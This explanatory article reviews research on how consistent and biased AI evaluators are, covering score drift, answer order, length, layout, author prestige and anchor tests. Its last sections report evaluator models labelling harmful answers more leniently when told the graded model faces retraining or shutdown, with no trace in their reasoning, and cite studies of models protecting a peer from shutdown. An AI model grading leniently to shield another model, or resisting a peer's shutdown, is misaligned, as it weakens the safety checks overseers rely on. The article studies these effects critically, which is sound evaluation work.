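Researchers at the University of Auckland tested whether AI peer reviewers repeat their scores. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that Zongrui Yang and colleagues collected nearly 14,000 AI reviews of 200 papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The models reviewed each paper ten times under identical conditions. The most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score in all ten reviews for 56.5% of papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%.

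Ten identical scores in a row is a demanding standard. If every paper were equally unstable, a model that gave its usual score on about 94.5% of runs would give 56.5% of papers ten identical scores, because 0.945^10 is about 0.565. Some papers are surely less stable than others, which makes the true average lower. Most changes were also small, with all ten scores staying within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model. Voss considers even a change from 6 to 7 a basic failure. That seems too harsh when the score is feedback to an author, but it is fair if the conference accepts papers at 7.

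Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, found that scores were less stable over fewer runs. They used 984 real submissions to ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, and had three downloadable models review each paper three times with each of five prompts. On average, the three scores did not all match for 36.9% of papers. For 20% of papers, the gap was more than half a point on a five-point scale.

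Much of this came from Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, which gave inconsistent scores to between 52% and 85% of papers, depending on the prompt, while Meta's Llama 3.3 did so for between 9% and 27%. With a one-line prompt that allowed fractional scores, Qwen's scores changed for 85% of papers, but by more than half a point for only 34%. With a prompt that required whole numbers, they changed for 61% of papers, always by at least a full point. A coarser scale can therefore make an evaluator look more consistent while making its score changes larger.

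The models' average error against human scores varied by only about 0.02 points from run to run, because some papers' scores rose while others fell by similar amounts. A conference that monitored only its average score would miss these changes to individual papers.

Hatzel and colleagues also compared the first and last in a series of Qwen reviews of unedited papers. The score rose for 27% of the papers and fell for 28%. An author who polished a paper and saw its score rise would therefore have had about a one in four chance of seeing a rise without changing anything. Auditors who alter an item to see whether its grade changes also need to measure how often the grade changes when the item stays the same.

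### Taking a vote

The usual remedy for unstable verdicts is to run the evaluator several times and take the majority verdict. Suppose an evaluator must accept or reject a paper, and each run independently has a 70% chance of giving its more common verdict. Two runs will both give that verdict 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both give the other one 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so they agree 58% of the time.

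The majority of three runs matches the usual verdict about 78% of the time (all three match in 34.3% of cases and exactly two in 44.1%). Further runs help less and less.

| Runs | Chance that the majority matches the usual verdict |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 78% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 11 | 92% |
| 15 | 95% |

Voting helps least on the closest cases. If each run has a 55% chance of giving the usual verdict, the majority verdict of eleven runs matches it only 63% of the time. For such a paper, recording a tie or sending it to a person makes more sense than doing hundreds of runs.

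Yagubyan's results show that some questions need more runs than others. Two evaluators each compared answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question, and their preferences flipped 13.6% of the time on average. If every run had that chance of departing from the usual verdict, the majority of three runs would match it 95% of the time. But the flip rate was above 20% on 28% of the questions, and at 20% it takes seven runs to pass 95%. An auditor who bases the number of runs on the average flip rate will use too few on the questions where the verdict is least certain.

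An auditor can have the evaluator rank the same work several times and combine the rankings by average position or a similar rule. Zhu and Zhang estimated by simulation that two such combined rankings would match exactly 94% of the time with three runs each, 98% with five and 99.9% with nine. They advise fixing the number of runs and the method of combining them beforehand, and keeping every run. Otherwise someone can re-run the evaluator until it gives the answer they want.

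Averaging repeated marks reduces noise but not bias. Suppose an essay deserves 60, and an evaluator gives it 65 on average, with individual marks typically 4 points above or below that. Averaging *k* independent runs divides the random error by the square root of *k*, so sixteen runs reduce it from 4 points to 1. The result is then close to 65, which is still five points too high.

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs can make a yes-or-no verdict less accurate. If the evaluator gives the wrong verdict on a piece of work 70% of the time, a single run is right 30% of the time, but a majority vote of eleven runs is right only 8% of the time.

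Yagubyan's results suggest that GPT-4o-mini favours the answer shown first. After 50 runs per question, its majority verdict picked the first answer on 72% of the questions, when about half would be expected if neither position had better answers overall. Repeating the comparison in the same order can't remove this bias, but showing the answers in each order for half of the runs would largely cancel it out. Auditors could also combine votes from different models, but this helps only where the models make different mistakes.

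### When the model changes

When an AI evaluator grades the same work twice, its two grades can differ much less than the grades of two different evaluators. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), several AI reviewers graded 150 papers. Two reviews of the same paper by the same language model differed by 0.12 to 0.81 points on average, depending on the model. But when every paper carried a statement that its authors had not used AI, one model's average grade was 8.08 and another's was 3.95.

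Replacing a model with its successor can cause a similar jump. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had AI models review submissions to ICLR 2027 before the conference made its decisions. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gave accept-side scores to 62% of 183 randomly chosen papers. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave them to 10% of the same papers. Ninety-five papers moved from accept to reject and none moved the other way. With Google's Gemini models, the share fell by almost the same amount, from 68% to 15% of 60 papers.

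Random variation cannot explain this. When Guo re-ran each Opus version on a smaller sample of just over 20 papers, only one paper per version crossed the acceptance threshold. Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. When Guo told both versions that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions and asked them to score accordingly, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the same sample and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

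Neither version's scores were close to the human reviewers'. On a separate set of 57 papers, 30% of the human scores were on the accept side, compared with 58% for the older version and 14% for the newer one. Even a pass mark carefully chosen for the older version would not have worked for the newer one seven months later.

To find out where the drop came from, Guo removed the scores from both versions' written reviews of 79 papers and had each version score every review without seeing the paper. Replacing an older review with a newer one lowered the share of accepted papers by 35 percentage points, averaged over the two versions as scorers. After Guo rewrote all the reviews in neutral language, the newer ones listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 in the older ones. So the newer version found more fault with the same papers, and was not merely applying a stricter pass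 mark to the same criticisms.

The two Opus versions agreed more on the order of the papers than on their scores. Their rankings of the 57 papers had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 between two runs of the same version on the smaller sample. If each version accepted its own top 30%, the two would agree on about 46 of 56 papers, up from 32 with the original scores. Accepting a fixed share makes a change of model less disruptive, but it did not measurably bring the verdicts closer to the human scores. It also forces the evaluator to accept 30% of every batch, however good or bad the batch is.

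### Hiding old items among new ones

An organisation can catch drift by keeping a set of already graded items, called anchors, and mixing them unmarked into later batches. If the evaluator grades the anchors differently from before, it has changed. Without anchors, a fall in the average score could equally mean that the new submissions are worse.

Rhodes and Kang (2026) used this method in *Beyond the Document*, which tests a document format developed by their company, AlphaBitCore. Two Claude models graded answers to questions about four sets of documents. In a later batch, Rhodes and Kang hid 60 answers per set that the same models had already graded. Each model's pass-or-fail verdicts matched its earlier ones on 97% to 100% of these repeated answers, so at most about two of the 60 verdicts per set changed.

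This is good evidence that neither grader drifted much between batches, although the company has not released the data and a pass-or-fail comparison can miss smaller changes in the scores. It does not show that the grades were right. Claude models both wrote the questions and graded the answers, and no human graders checked them.

Sixty anchors are enough to detect a large change. A drop like the one between the two Opus versions would change about 31 of the 60 verdicts if the anchors resembled Guo's papers. The set is less useful for detecting small changes, because even if all 60 verdicts match, the true rate of changed verdicts could still be as high as about 5%. Including many borderline items makes the set more sensitive, since their verdicts are the first to change.

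The direction of the changes helps separate drift from noise. Noise moves some anchors up and others down, as it did with the unedited ACL papers. In contrast, all 95 papers that changed sides between the Opus versions moved down. An auditor who finds ten changed anchors should worry much more if all ten fell than if five rose and five fell.

Anchors also need to stay private, because a newer model may have seen published items in training. When Guo gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the titles of 60 ICLR 2026 papers, it recognised 28 and correctly named the first author of 27. Grading a published paper tests such a model's memory as well as its judgment. If people grade the anchors too, the organisation can also see whether a new version has moved closer to human judgment or further away.

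### Evaluators that are repeatable and wrong

Without those human grades, an evaluator could pass every repeat test and anchor check while making the same mistakes each time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two models small enough to run on a personal computer, Meta's LLaMA-3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Each model scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people scored the same answers without seeing the models' scores.

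| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with three identical scores | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average excess over the human score | 23 points | 10 points |

LLaMA was the more repeatable of the two, but its scores were further from the human ones. On maths questions, its scores had almost no correlation with the human scores (0.03). The nine people agreed closely with each other, with an average correlation of 0.97 between pairs, so human inconsistency doesn't explain the gap. Examiners usually agree far less than this on essays. Agreement may have been higher here because the answers came from a small version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and many were plainly bad.

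Both evaluators are old and small, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. But the OpRaise study of university essays found the same combination of high repeatability and poor agreement in much newer models. Averaging more runs would barely change LLaMA's scores, because nearly all of its runs were already identical. Subtracting 23 points from every score would correct the average, but many of the answers would still be ranked in the wrong order.

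## Changing features that should not affect the grade

A paired test can reveal a fixed preference, such as one for long answers, that repeat grading cannot. The auditor makes two versions of an item that differ in one feature that shouldn't matter, has the evaluator grade each in a new conversation, and counts how often the verdict changes.

The reversal rate is the share of pairs in which the two versions get different verdicts:

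reversal rate = pairs with different verdicts / pairs graded

Suppose an evaluator accepts or rejects 200 essays, once as plain paragraphs and once with the same sentences set out as bullet points.

| | Bulleted version accepted | Bulleted version rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version accepted | 60 | 4 | 64 |
| Plain version rejected | 20 | 116 | 136 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The verdict changed for 24 essays, a reversal rate of 12%, but some of those changes are noise. If 5% of verdicts change when the auditor resubmits identical essays, noise alone would produce about 10 reversals. As with anchors, the direction of the changes is more informative than the reversal rate. Of the 24 essays, 20 moved up and 4 moved down, which raised the acceptance rate from 32% to 40%. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 650 audits.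 For marks on a scale, the auditor can compare the average marks of the two versions.

Before the evaluator grades anything, the auditor has to confirm that the change did not affect the quality of the work. Swapping the order of two answers, adding blank lines or replacing an author's name is safe, because the work stays the same. Rewriting is riskier, because a longer version may explain something the original left out and a paraphrase may lose an important qualification. In those cases the evaluator may be right to change its verdict. People should therefore compare each rewrite with its original without knowing which is which, and the auditor should drop any pair in which they see a difference in quality.

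### Swapping two answers

*Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, October 2026) isolates the effect of answer order unusually well. The study tested four small downloadable models, three from Alibaba's Qwen3 series and one from Meta. On 100 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, repeating a comparison in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the two answers changed between 19 and 47. The study also tested the swap on larger sets of pairs.

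| Model | Changed on repeat (of 100) | Changed on swap (of 100) | Changed on swap, 534 JudgeBench pairs | Changed on swap, 1,802 MT-Bench pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 47 | 50% | 38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 19 | 31% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 30 | 37% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 43 | 40% | 19% |

The repeats matched because the team turned off random sampling and ran the models on its own machines. Every changed verdict among the 100 therefore came from the swap. A repeat test would have given a perfect score to Qwen3-1.7B, even though the swap changed its verdicts about as often as if each had been decided by a coin toss.

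A consistent verdict can still be wrong. When the models picked the same answer in both orders, that answer was correct only 60% to 69% of the time.

Grading every pair in both orders doubles the computation, so Shaik and colleagues tried to predict from one order whether the verdict would reverse in the other. They trained a simple statistical classifier on each model's internal activity just before its verdict. Given one pair whose verdict would reverse and one whose verdict wouldn't, the classifier correctly identified which was which 62% to 85% of the time on JudgeBench, depending on the model. It did better than a predictor that used the model's stated confidence, the lengths of the answers and several other clues. But it requires access to the model's internals, which commercial services don't provide.

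Larger models reverse less often, but they still do. When Norman and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, the median reversal rate among 16 models was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 8% to 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. They were the two most accurate models on JudgeBench, and an evaluator that can work out the correct answer should be less affected by its position.

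An evaluator can have a low position bias and still have a high reversal rate. Suppose it reverses on 30 of 100 pairs, choosing whichever answer comes first on 15 of them and whichever comes last on the other 15. Over both orders it picks the first answer half the time, so its position bias is zero, yet 30 verdicts still depend on the order. Position bias matters most to someone comparing two AI systems over thousands of questions, where opposite errors cancel, but that doesn't help an applicant whose own case depends on the order.

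The reversal rate also depends on whether the evaluator may declare a tie. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had OpenAI models compare summaries of 50 articles in both orders, and ran the test three times. When GPT-5-mini had to pick a winner, it picked different summaries in the two orders 42% to 46% of the time. When it could declare a tie, that fell to between 31% and 37%. If we also count the cases where it declared a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other, its verdicts disagreed 57% to 59% of the time. An audit should report both rates, because allowing ties reduced how often GPT-5-mini picked different winners but increased how often its verdicts disagreed overall.

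An organisation that grades outputs in pairs should judge each pair in both orders, accept a winner only when the two verdicts agree, and otherwise record a tie.

### Length and layout

In most paired tests, the auditor starts with a list of suspected biases. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, listed 12 and automated the edits needed to measure them. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which also covers 12, found that even strong evaluators such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained highly susceptible to several. Such lists leave out biases that nobody has thought of, so *BiasScope* (2026) uses another AI model to introduce possible biases into test items and checks which biases affect the evaluator.

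A preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, *Auditing the Judge*, starts from human judgments instead. The team looked for features, such as a professional tone, that might explain why evaluators and people disagreed. It then took cases where the evaluator and people agreed, edited one feature and checked whether the evaluator's preference changed. Starting from agreement is sensible because the original verdict is probably right, so a reversal is more likely to be a mistake.

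According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), the team drew on 1,830 disagreements from five public datasets and measured these average reversal rates:

| Change to the answer | Average reversal rate |
|---|---|
| Recast as a comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| More focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| More professional tone | 15.4% |
| More technical jargon | 8.3% |
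| Recast as a narrative | 7.9% |

In the article's breakdown, 28.6% is the rate for lists alone, but EconoTimes' summary gives it as the average for all five features, which is actually 16%. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, lists reversed 39.4% of verdicts, and changing the answers' length reversed 36.6% in a separate test.

Some of these reversals may be good judgment, since turning an answer into a comprehensive list can make it more complete, and a focus on implementation can make it more useful. The lowest rates may be mostly noise, since Yagubyan's two evaluators changed their preferences 13.6% of the time with no edit. GPT-4o was released in May 2024, so its figures are weak evidence about evaluators in late 2026. The preprint's proposed remedy is to estimate how strongly each feature affects the evaluator and subtract that effect from its verdicts, without retraining it. This corrected about 32%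 of the shifts that the team attributed to bias.

Other researchers have found much weaker effects of length. Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the evaluator's verdict. It was below 0.011 for all 21 models, and 0.003 for GPT-4o. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik rewrote answers to different lengths and found GPT-4o almost neutral, at −0.04 on a scale where zero means no preference. Meta's Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers (0.24 to 0.44), while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones (−0.12).

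These findings can be compatible with a 36.6% reversal rate. If a change in length makes GPT-4o switch to the longer answer about as often as to the shorter one, it will reverse often but show almost no overall preference. An auditor who measures only the average preference would miss that instability, and one who measures only reversals could mistake it for a preference for long answers.

Soumik also cut some answers off partway through, and the evaluators preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases. This is good evidence that Claude Sonnet 4 detects missing content despite its preference for short answers. The evidence is weaker for the models that prefer long answers, because the complete version was also longer.

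Layout had the largest effect in Soumik's tests. The five evaluators' style preferences ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of markdown, the code that chatbots use for headings, bold type and bullet points, while their position bias was never above 0.04. An organisation can remove much of the style preference by converting every submission to plain text before grading, unless the layout carries meaning, as in a table or a computer program.

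### Authors' names and institutions

Researchers have long tested employers for discrimination by sending them matching CVs under different names. An AI evaluator is easier to test because it keeps no memory between conversations and an auditor can send it the same paper thousands of times.

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Justice in Judgment*, had nine models review 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, half of which the conference had accepted. They attached each paper to eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities in turn, using both male and female names. Each time the name of a stronger university and that of a weaker one produced different scores, they recorded which was higher. These are the results of four of the models on the accepted papers:

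| Model | Stronger university scored higher | Weaker university scored higher | Same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% | 7.4% | 67.4% |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7% | 9.8% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3% | 6.2% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% | 1.1% | 97.2% |

All nine models favoured the stronger universities. Some reviews openly cited the affiliation as evidence, as in "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign." The effect on decisions was smaller than the table might suggest. With QwQ 32B, the choice between a stronger and a weaker university changed the share of papers crossing the acceptance threshold by four or five percentage points. Among rejected papers, 21.4% moved above the threshold under a stronger university's name and 17.5% under a weaker one. Among accepted papers, 3.2% fell below it under a stronger name and 7.9% under a weaker one.

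The team also looked for preferences too small to change the printed score. A model assigns a probability to every possible score, so the team could calculate the average:

soft rating = sum of (each possible score × its probability)

If a model gives a 60% probability to a score of 6 and 40% to a 7, its soft rating is 6.4. If a better-known university shifts those probabilities to 55% and 45%, the soft rating rises to 6.45, but the most likely score is still 6. On this measure, Llama 3.1 70B, which looked almost neutral in the table, favoured the stronger university in 56.8% of comparisons and the weaker one in 27.7%. Macharla Vasu and colleagues call this hidden bias. The result is good evidence that the model favours prestige but little evidence of how strongly, because they rounded soft ratings to two decimal places and counted a gap of 0.01 points as a win.

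Gender effects were smaller and inconsistent. For authors at the University of Gondar in Ethiopia, Mistral Small scored women higher in 10.1% of comparisons and men higher in 5.1%. For authors at MIT, the figures were 6.2% and 5.2%. Other models tended to score men higher. The author's publication record had a larger effect than gender. Listing 100 publications in top venues instead of none raised the score in roughly 20% to 50% of comparisons, depending on the model.

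In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini ten papers from *PNAS*, a leading general science journal, with every combination of 40 invented author names and four universities. The model produced about 400,000 outputs with names attached and 500 without. As a reviewer, it recommended rejecting 6.7% of the anonymous submissions and 5.0% of the named ones. A less prestigious university raised the rejection rate by 0.5 percentage points and lowered the quality score the model gave by about 0.6%. The average effects of gender and race were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

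Howell and colleagues describe affiliation as "a decisive status cue", which seems too strong for an effect of half a percentage point. But the model seldom rejected these papers because they were good, which left little room for a bigger effect, and the effect might be larger for borderline papers. Repeating the test also can't make up for having only ten papers. When the model acted as an editor deciding which papers to send for review, its rejection rate stayed between 9.97% and 10.02% whatever the name, probably because it nearly always rejected the same one of the ten.

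An auditor can test whether an author's identity affects grades by having the evaluator grade each paper with and without the author's details. If the scores differ, the details are affecting them. The organisation can then leave the details out of all future submissions to prevent this. It needs to keep the named copies for later audits, because an auditor can't learn how the evaluator would treat names from its grades on anonymous papers.

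Anonymous grading works only if the evaluator can't work out who the author is. GPT-4o-mini could name who really wrote six of the ten *PNAS* papers. The papers were too recent to be in its training data, but their titles and authors apparently were, in some cases through earlier press coverage. Howell and colleagues reworded the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify anyone. Before relying on anonymous grading, auditors should check whether the evaluator can identify the authors and confirm that any rewording hasn't made the paper better or worse.

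### Pairs with a known answer

An auditor can also build pairs of answers for which the right verdict is certain. If the two answers are identical, the evaluator should declare a tie, because nothing in the answers justifies a preference. If they are identical except for a flaw the auditor planted in one, the evaluator should choose the other.

An evaluator must pass both the identical-pair test and the planted-flaw test, because it can pass either one for a bad reason. An evaluator that always declares a tie would pass the first but miss every planted flaw. One that always picks a winner might catch every planted flaw, but it would also prefer one of two equally good applicants.

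Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) ran both tests in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*. They borrow the term for the faint signal that a light sensor produces in complete darkness, and use it to mean an evaluator's preference between identical texts. They took 102 tasks from RewardBench 2, a public test set that labels one answer to each question as better than the others. Each evaluator compared the better answer with an exact copy and with a worse answer of similar length. It made both comparisons under neutral instructions and under strict ones, which set a higher bar for declaring a winner.

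An evaluator passed only if the results showed with 95% confidence that it invented preferences less than 5% of the time and chose the better answer at least 75% of the time.

| Evaluator | Instructions | Invented preferences (of 102) | Chose the better answer | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 0 | 82% | Both |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 0 | 59% | Identical pairs only |
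| Qwen3.6-35B | Neutral | 0 | 87% | Both |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Strict | 0 | 79% | Identical pairs only |
| Qwen3.8 | Neutral | 0 | 91% | Both |
| Qwen3.8 | Strict | 0 | 90% | Both |
| gpt-oss-120b | Neutral | 2 | 89% | Better answer only |
| gpt-oss-120b | Strict | 0 | 87% | Both |

The results for Qwen2.5-32B show why testing with identical pairs isn't enough. The strict instructions raised its ties from 1 to 67 in 204 comparisons between a better and a worse answer. It chose the worse answer 16 times instead of 35, but it also missed many real differences. The strict instructions may suit a teacher who can review the ties, but they would add little to a system that must choose a winner each time.

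The other failures were narrow. Qwen3.6-35B chose the better answer 79% of the time, but the lower end of its uncertainty range was 74.5%, half a point below the required 75%. gpt-oss invented a preference in only two of 102 pairs, or 2%, but with so few pairs the true rate could be as high as 6%. Usami and colleagues note that the results didn't show gpt-oss's rate was low enough, which doesn't mean it was too high.

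An overall pass can also hide a weak area. In a further experiment on 485 tasks, one Qwen3.5 model passed both tests under both prompts. But with the strict prompt, it chose the better answer in only 58 of 154 comparisons on questions that required following precise instructions. The overall result would have badly misled an organisation that planned to use the model to check compliance with instructions.

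The labels in a public test set may be wrong, so Usami and colleagues ran another experiment with short computer programs. For each of 96 tasks, they wrote a correct program, a second correct program with different code, and a faulty one. They checked the programs on every permitted input, 51,960 in all. Checking every input establishes whether a change affected quality, at least if quality means giving the right output. Three evaluators declared a tie on every identical pair and on every pair of correct programs. All three also passed the test with faulty programs, and gpt-oss identified the correct program every time. However, the programs were very simple, and few kinds of work allow such a complete check.

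In another study, evaluators were much better at approving good work than at catching errors. AICET, an educational technology centre at the National University of Singapore, had 14 models assess feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Its paper *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* reports that the models recognised more than 96% of correct feedback but caught less than 25% of incorrect feedback. If 90% of the feedback were correct, such an evaluator would be correct about 89% of the time while missing three-quarters of the errors. Auditors should therefore always report separately the share of errors that an evaluator catches.

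### RAND's test kit and Google's advice

Making these pairs by hand is slow. In February 2026 RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, released free software that generates them. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, describe what it produces from a set of answers:

- copies with extra blank lines, spaces or indentation
- paraphrases, and longer and shorter versions
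- versions rewritten to deserve the opposite verdict
- exact duplicates, for repeat testing
- new answers written to deserve each mark on a scale
- edited records of an AI agent's work, with a rule violation added or removed

A person can then accept, edit or reject each one. When the software tried to add violations to the agent records, people had to correct 14 of the 16, mainly because the editing model's safety restrictions interfered.

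Dev and colleagues tried the software on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, with about ten items per test. They used school essays marked from 1 to 6 and two sets of AI answers that the evaluators judged harmful or not. The table gives the share of items on which the evaluators' scores matched the expected ones, averaged over the four models.

| Change | School essays | HarmBench (harmful answers) | FORTRESS (security risks) |
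|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact duplicate) | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Blank lines, spaces or indentation | 35–53% | 50–62% | 73–83% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Longer version | 43% | 77% | 65% |
| Rewritten to deserve the opposite verdict | Not tested | 63% | 50% |

They conclude that no evaluator was reliable on every task, and that changes in layout reduced reliability more than changes in wording. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is doubtful. On the essays, the evaluators did about as badly on exact duplicates as on copies with a new layout, so the layout can't explain most of the failures. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing reduced reliability more than changing the layout did. Each test also had only ten items, so a single item changes a model's score by ten percentage points.

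The results for agents are easier to interpret, although they cover only 16 records of each kind. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet here, missed 5 of the 16 added violations, while the other three models missed 2 each. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake more often, objecting to 4 of the 16 records edited to comply with the rules.

Google's October 2026 guidance describes a three-part method, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. First, teams should grade the same output several times and treat large swings in the grade as a sign that the rubric is ambiguous. Second, they should measure the evaluator's agreement with human experts using a statistic that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa. Third, they should use several evaluators, giving each one a single criterion to score and running at least two different models on the same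 output.

Scoring each criterion separately addresses what Google calls a halo effect, in which polished writing raises the score for factual accuracy. Auditors can use a paired test to check whether the separation works. If tidying an answer's layout raises its accuracy score, the halo effect is still present.

Google recommends comparing two models to spot problems without immediate human review, but the two may share a bias. All five of Soumik's evaluators had a style bias, mostly in favour of markdown, so two of them could agree that a neatly formatted wrong answer was better. Google's guidance lists order and length as known sources of bias, but none of its three parts directly tests for them. A team that follows it should add paired tests for each model before relying on the models' agreement.

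## Hiding consequences, earlier scores and labels from the AI evaluator

An AI evaluator's prompt often contains more than the work and the rubric. Grading software may add the previous round's score, the name of the system that produced the work, or a note about what happens to work that fails. An organisation can blind the evaluator by leaving these out. To test whether they change the scores, an auditor can have the evaluator grade each item with and without them, as in the paired test for authors' names.

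In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) used this design on answers written under social pressure. An AI model answered a question, read six statements attributed to named people, and answered again. Six evaluators then rated the revised answer from 1 to 5, once with the statements in view and once without.

Seeing the statements changed the ratings of identical answers, but not always in the same direction. On one set of questions, Mistral 7B's ratings were higher than its blind ratings when all six statements were correct, and lower when all six were wrong. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini showed the opposite pattern, and Qwen2.5 7B's ratings hardly changed. Averaging across evaluators could hide these shifts, so auditors should report each evaluator's results separately.

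### Telling the evaluator what its verdict will cause

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether evaluators go easier on an AI system when they are told what their verdicts will do to it. The team collected 1,520 answers before any grading began and never changed them. The answers responded to two sets of risky requests, HarmBench and WildGuard, and to the ordinary questions of MT-Bench. They came in four kinds:

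- safe and helpful answers
- borderline answers, which on the two risky sets presented partly harmful content as general knowledge
- refusals
- openly harmful answers

Three evaluators labelled every answer safe or unsafe under four system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a request. The baseline prompt was "You are a helpful AI assistant." The other three each added a short notice. One stated that models with low scores would be retrained, another that they would be shut down permanently, and the last that models with high scores would be deployed to millions of users. Labelling 1,520 answers this way produced 18,240 judgments.

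Gupta and colleagues measured the effect as a verdict shift:

verdict shift = percentage labelled unsafe with the notice − percentage labelled unsafe without it

A negative verdict shift means that the evaluator became more lenient. The largest shift on the two risky sets came from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It labelled 33.1% of the borderline HarmBench answers unsafe under the baseline prompt and 23.3% under the prompt with the promise of deployment. That is a verdict shift of −9.8 percentage points, or a 30% drop from the baseline rate.

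The borderline answers moved most, as one would expect of close calls. These are their verdict shifts in percentage points:

| Evaluator and test set | Unsafe at baseline | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, HarmBench | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, HarmBench | 33.1% | −7.1 | −2.3 | −9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3, HarmBench | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −7.3 |
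| Qwen2.5-72B, WildGuard | 41.3% | 0.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, WildGuard | 34.9% | −1.5 | −6.5 | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, WildGuard | 43.3% | −2.7 | −3.3 | −4.0 |

Each evaluator became 2.2 to 3.5 points more lenient under each notice, averaged over all four kinds of answer in these two sets.

The team had expected the promise of deployment to make evaluators stricter, since a mistake would then reach millions of people. They call the result a paradox and suggest that training has made models avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high. A simpler explanation is that evaluators lean towards helping the model being graded. This would make them lenient under all three notices, because a lenient verdict spares that model retraining or shutdown, or earns it a wider release. But shutdown, the gravest threat, had the smallest average effect, which fits neither explanation well.

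### How strong the evidence on consequences is

The leniency is much clearer on HarmBench than on WildGuard. Each test set has 36 comparisons, one for each combination of evaluator, notice and kind of answer. The share of answers labelled unsafe fell in 30 of the HarmBench comparisons and rose in 3, while on WildGuard it fell in 16 and rose in 13. Gupta and colleagues report that the share fell or stayed the same in 58 of the 72 comparisons, but their detailed results give 56, including 10 with no change. Their significance test also wrongly treats the 72 comparisons as independent. All three notices are compared with the same baseline run, so an unusually strict baseline would make all three look lenient.

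On MT-Bench, all three evaluators became stricter about refusals, labelling them unsafe more often under every notice. DeepSeek-V3 went from 55% to 66% under the threat of shutdown. These verdicts may not mean much, because "unsafe" is an odd label for a refusal to answer an ordinary question. At least one shift towards leniency reduced errors, as Qwen2.5-72B wrongly flagged 10% of the safe HarmBench answers at baseline and only 7.3% under each notice.

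The experiment also lacked a control notice of similar length that mentioned no consequences. Each notice described both the setting (a safety programme, an audit or a deployment decision) and what would follow from the scores, so we can't tell which part mattered, or whether any extra text would have had the same effect. Each evaluator also judged each answer only once per prompt. DeepSeek-R1 ran with random sampling on, so some of its verdicts would have changed even if the prompt had not.

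Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had taken the consequences into account. They looked for terms such as "retrain", "shut down", "millions of users" and "my score", and reported no matches in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that people who monitor a model's reasoning would not notice the bias.

That conclusion goes too far. A keyword search would miss a sentence such as "a harsh rating seems unfair here", which a human reader might catch. It is also surprising that the search found no matches at all, because the list included "consequence", "production" and "permanently", ordinary words we would expect to see occasionally in reasoning about dangerous requests. The detailed results also list only 3,460 judgments by this model under the three notices. Someone should read a sample of the reasoning before relying on the absence of matches.

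The evaluators were open models released in 2024 and early 2025, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication on the frontier models of 2026. The nearest evidence comes from *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* and a follow-up, *Peer Preservation in LLMs: A Replication and Deep Dive*, in which newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to protect a colleague threatened with shutdown. In the follow-up, models protected a human employee facing dismissal about as much. But these models also had information about how well they had worked with the colleague in the past, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of consequences.

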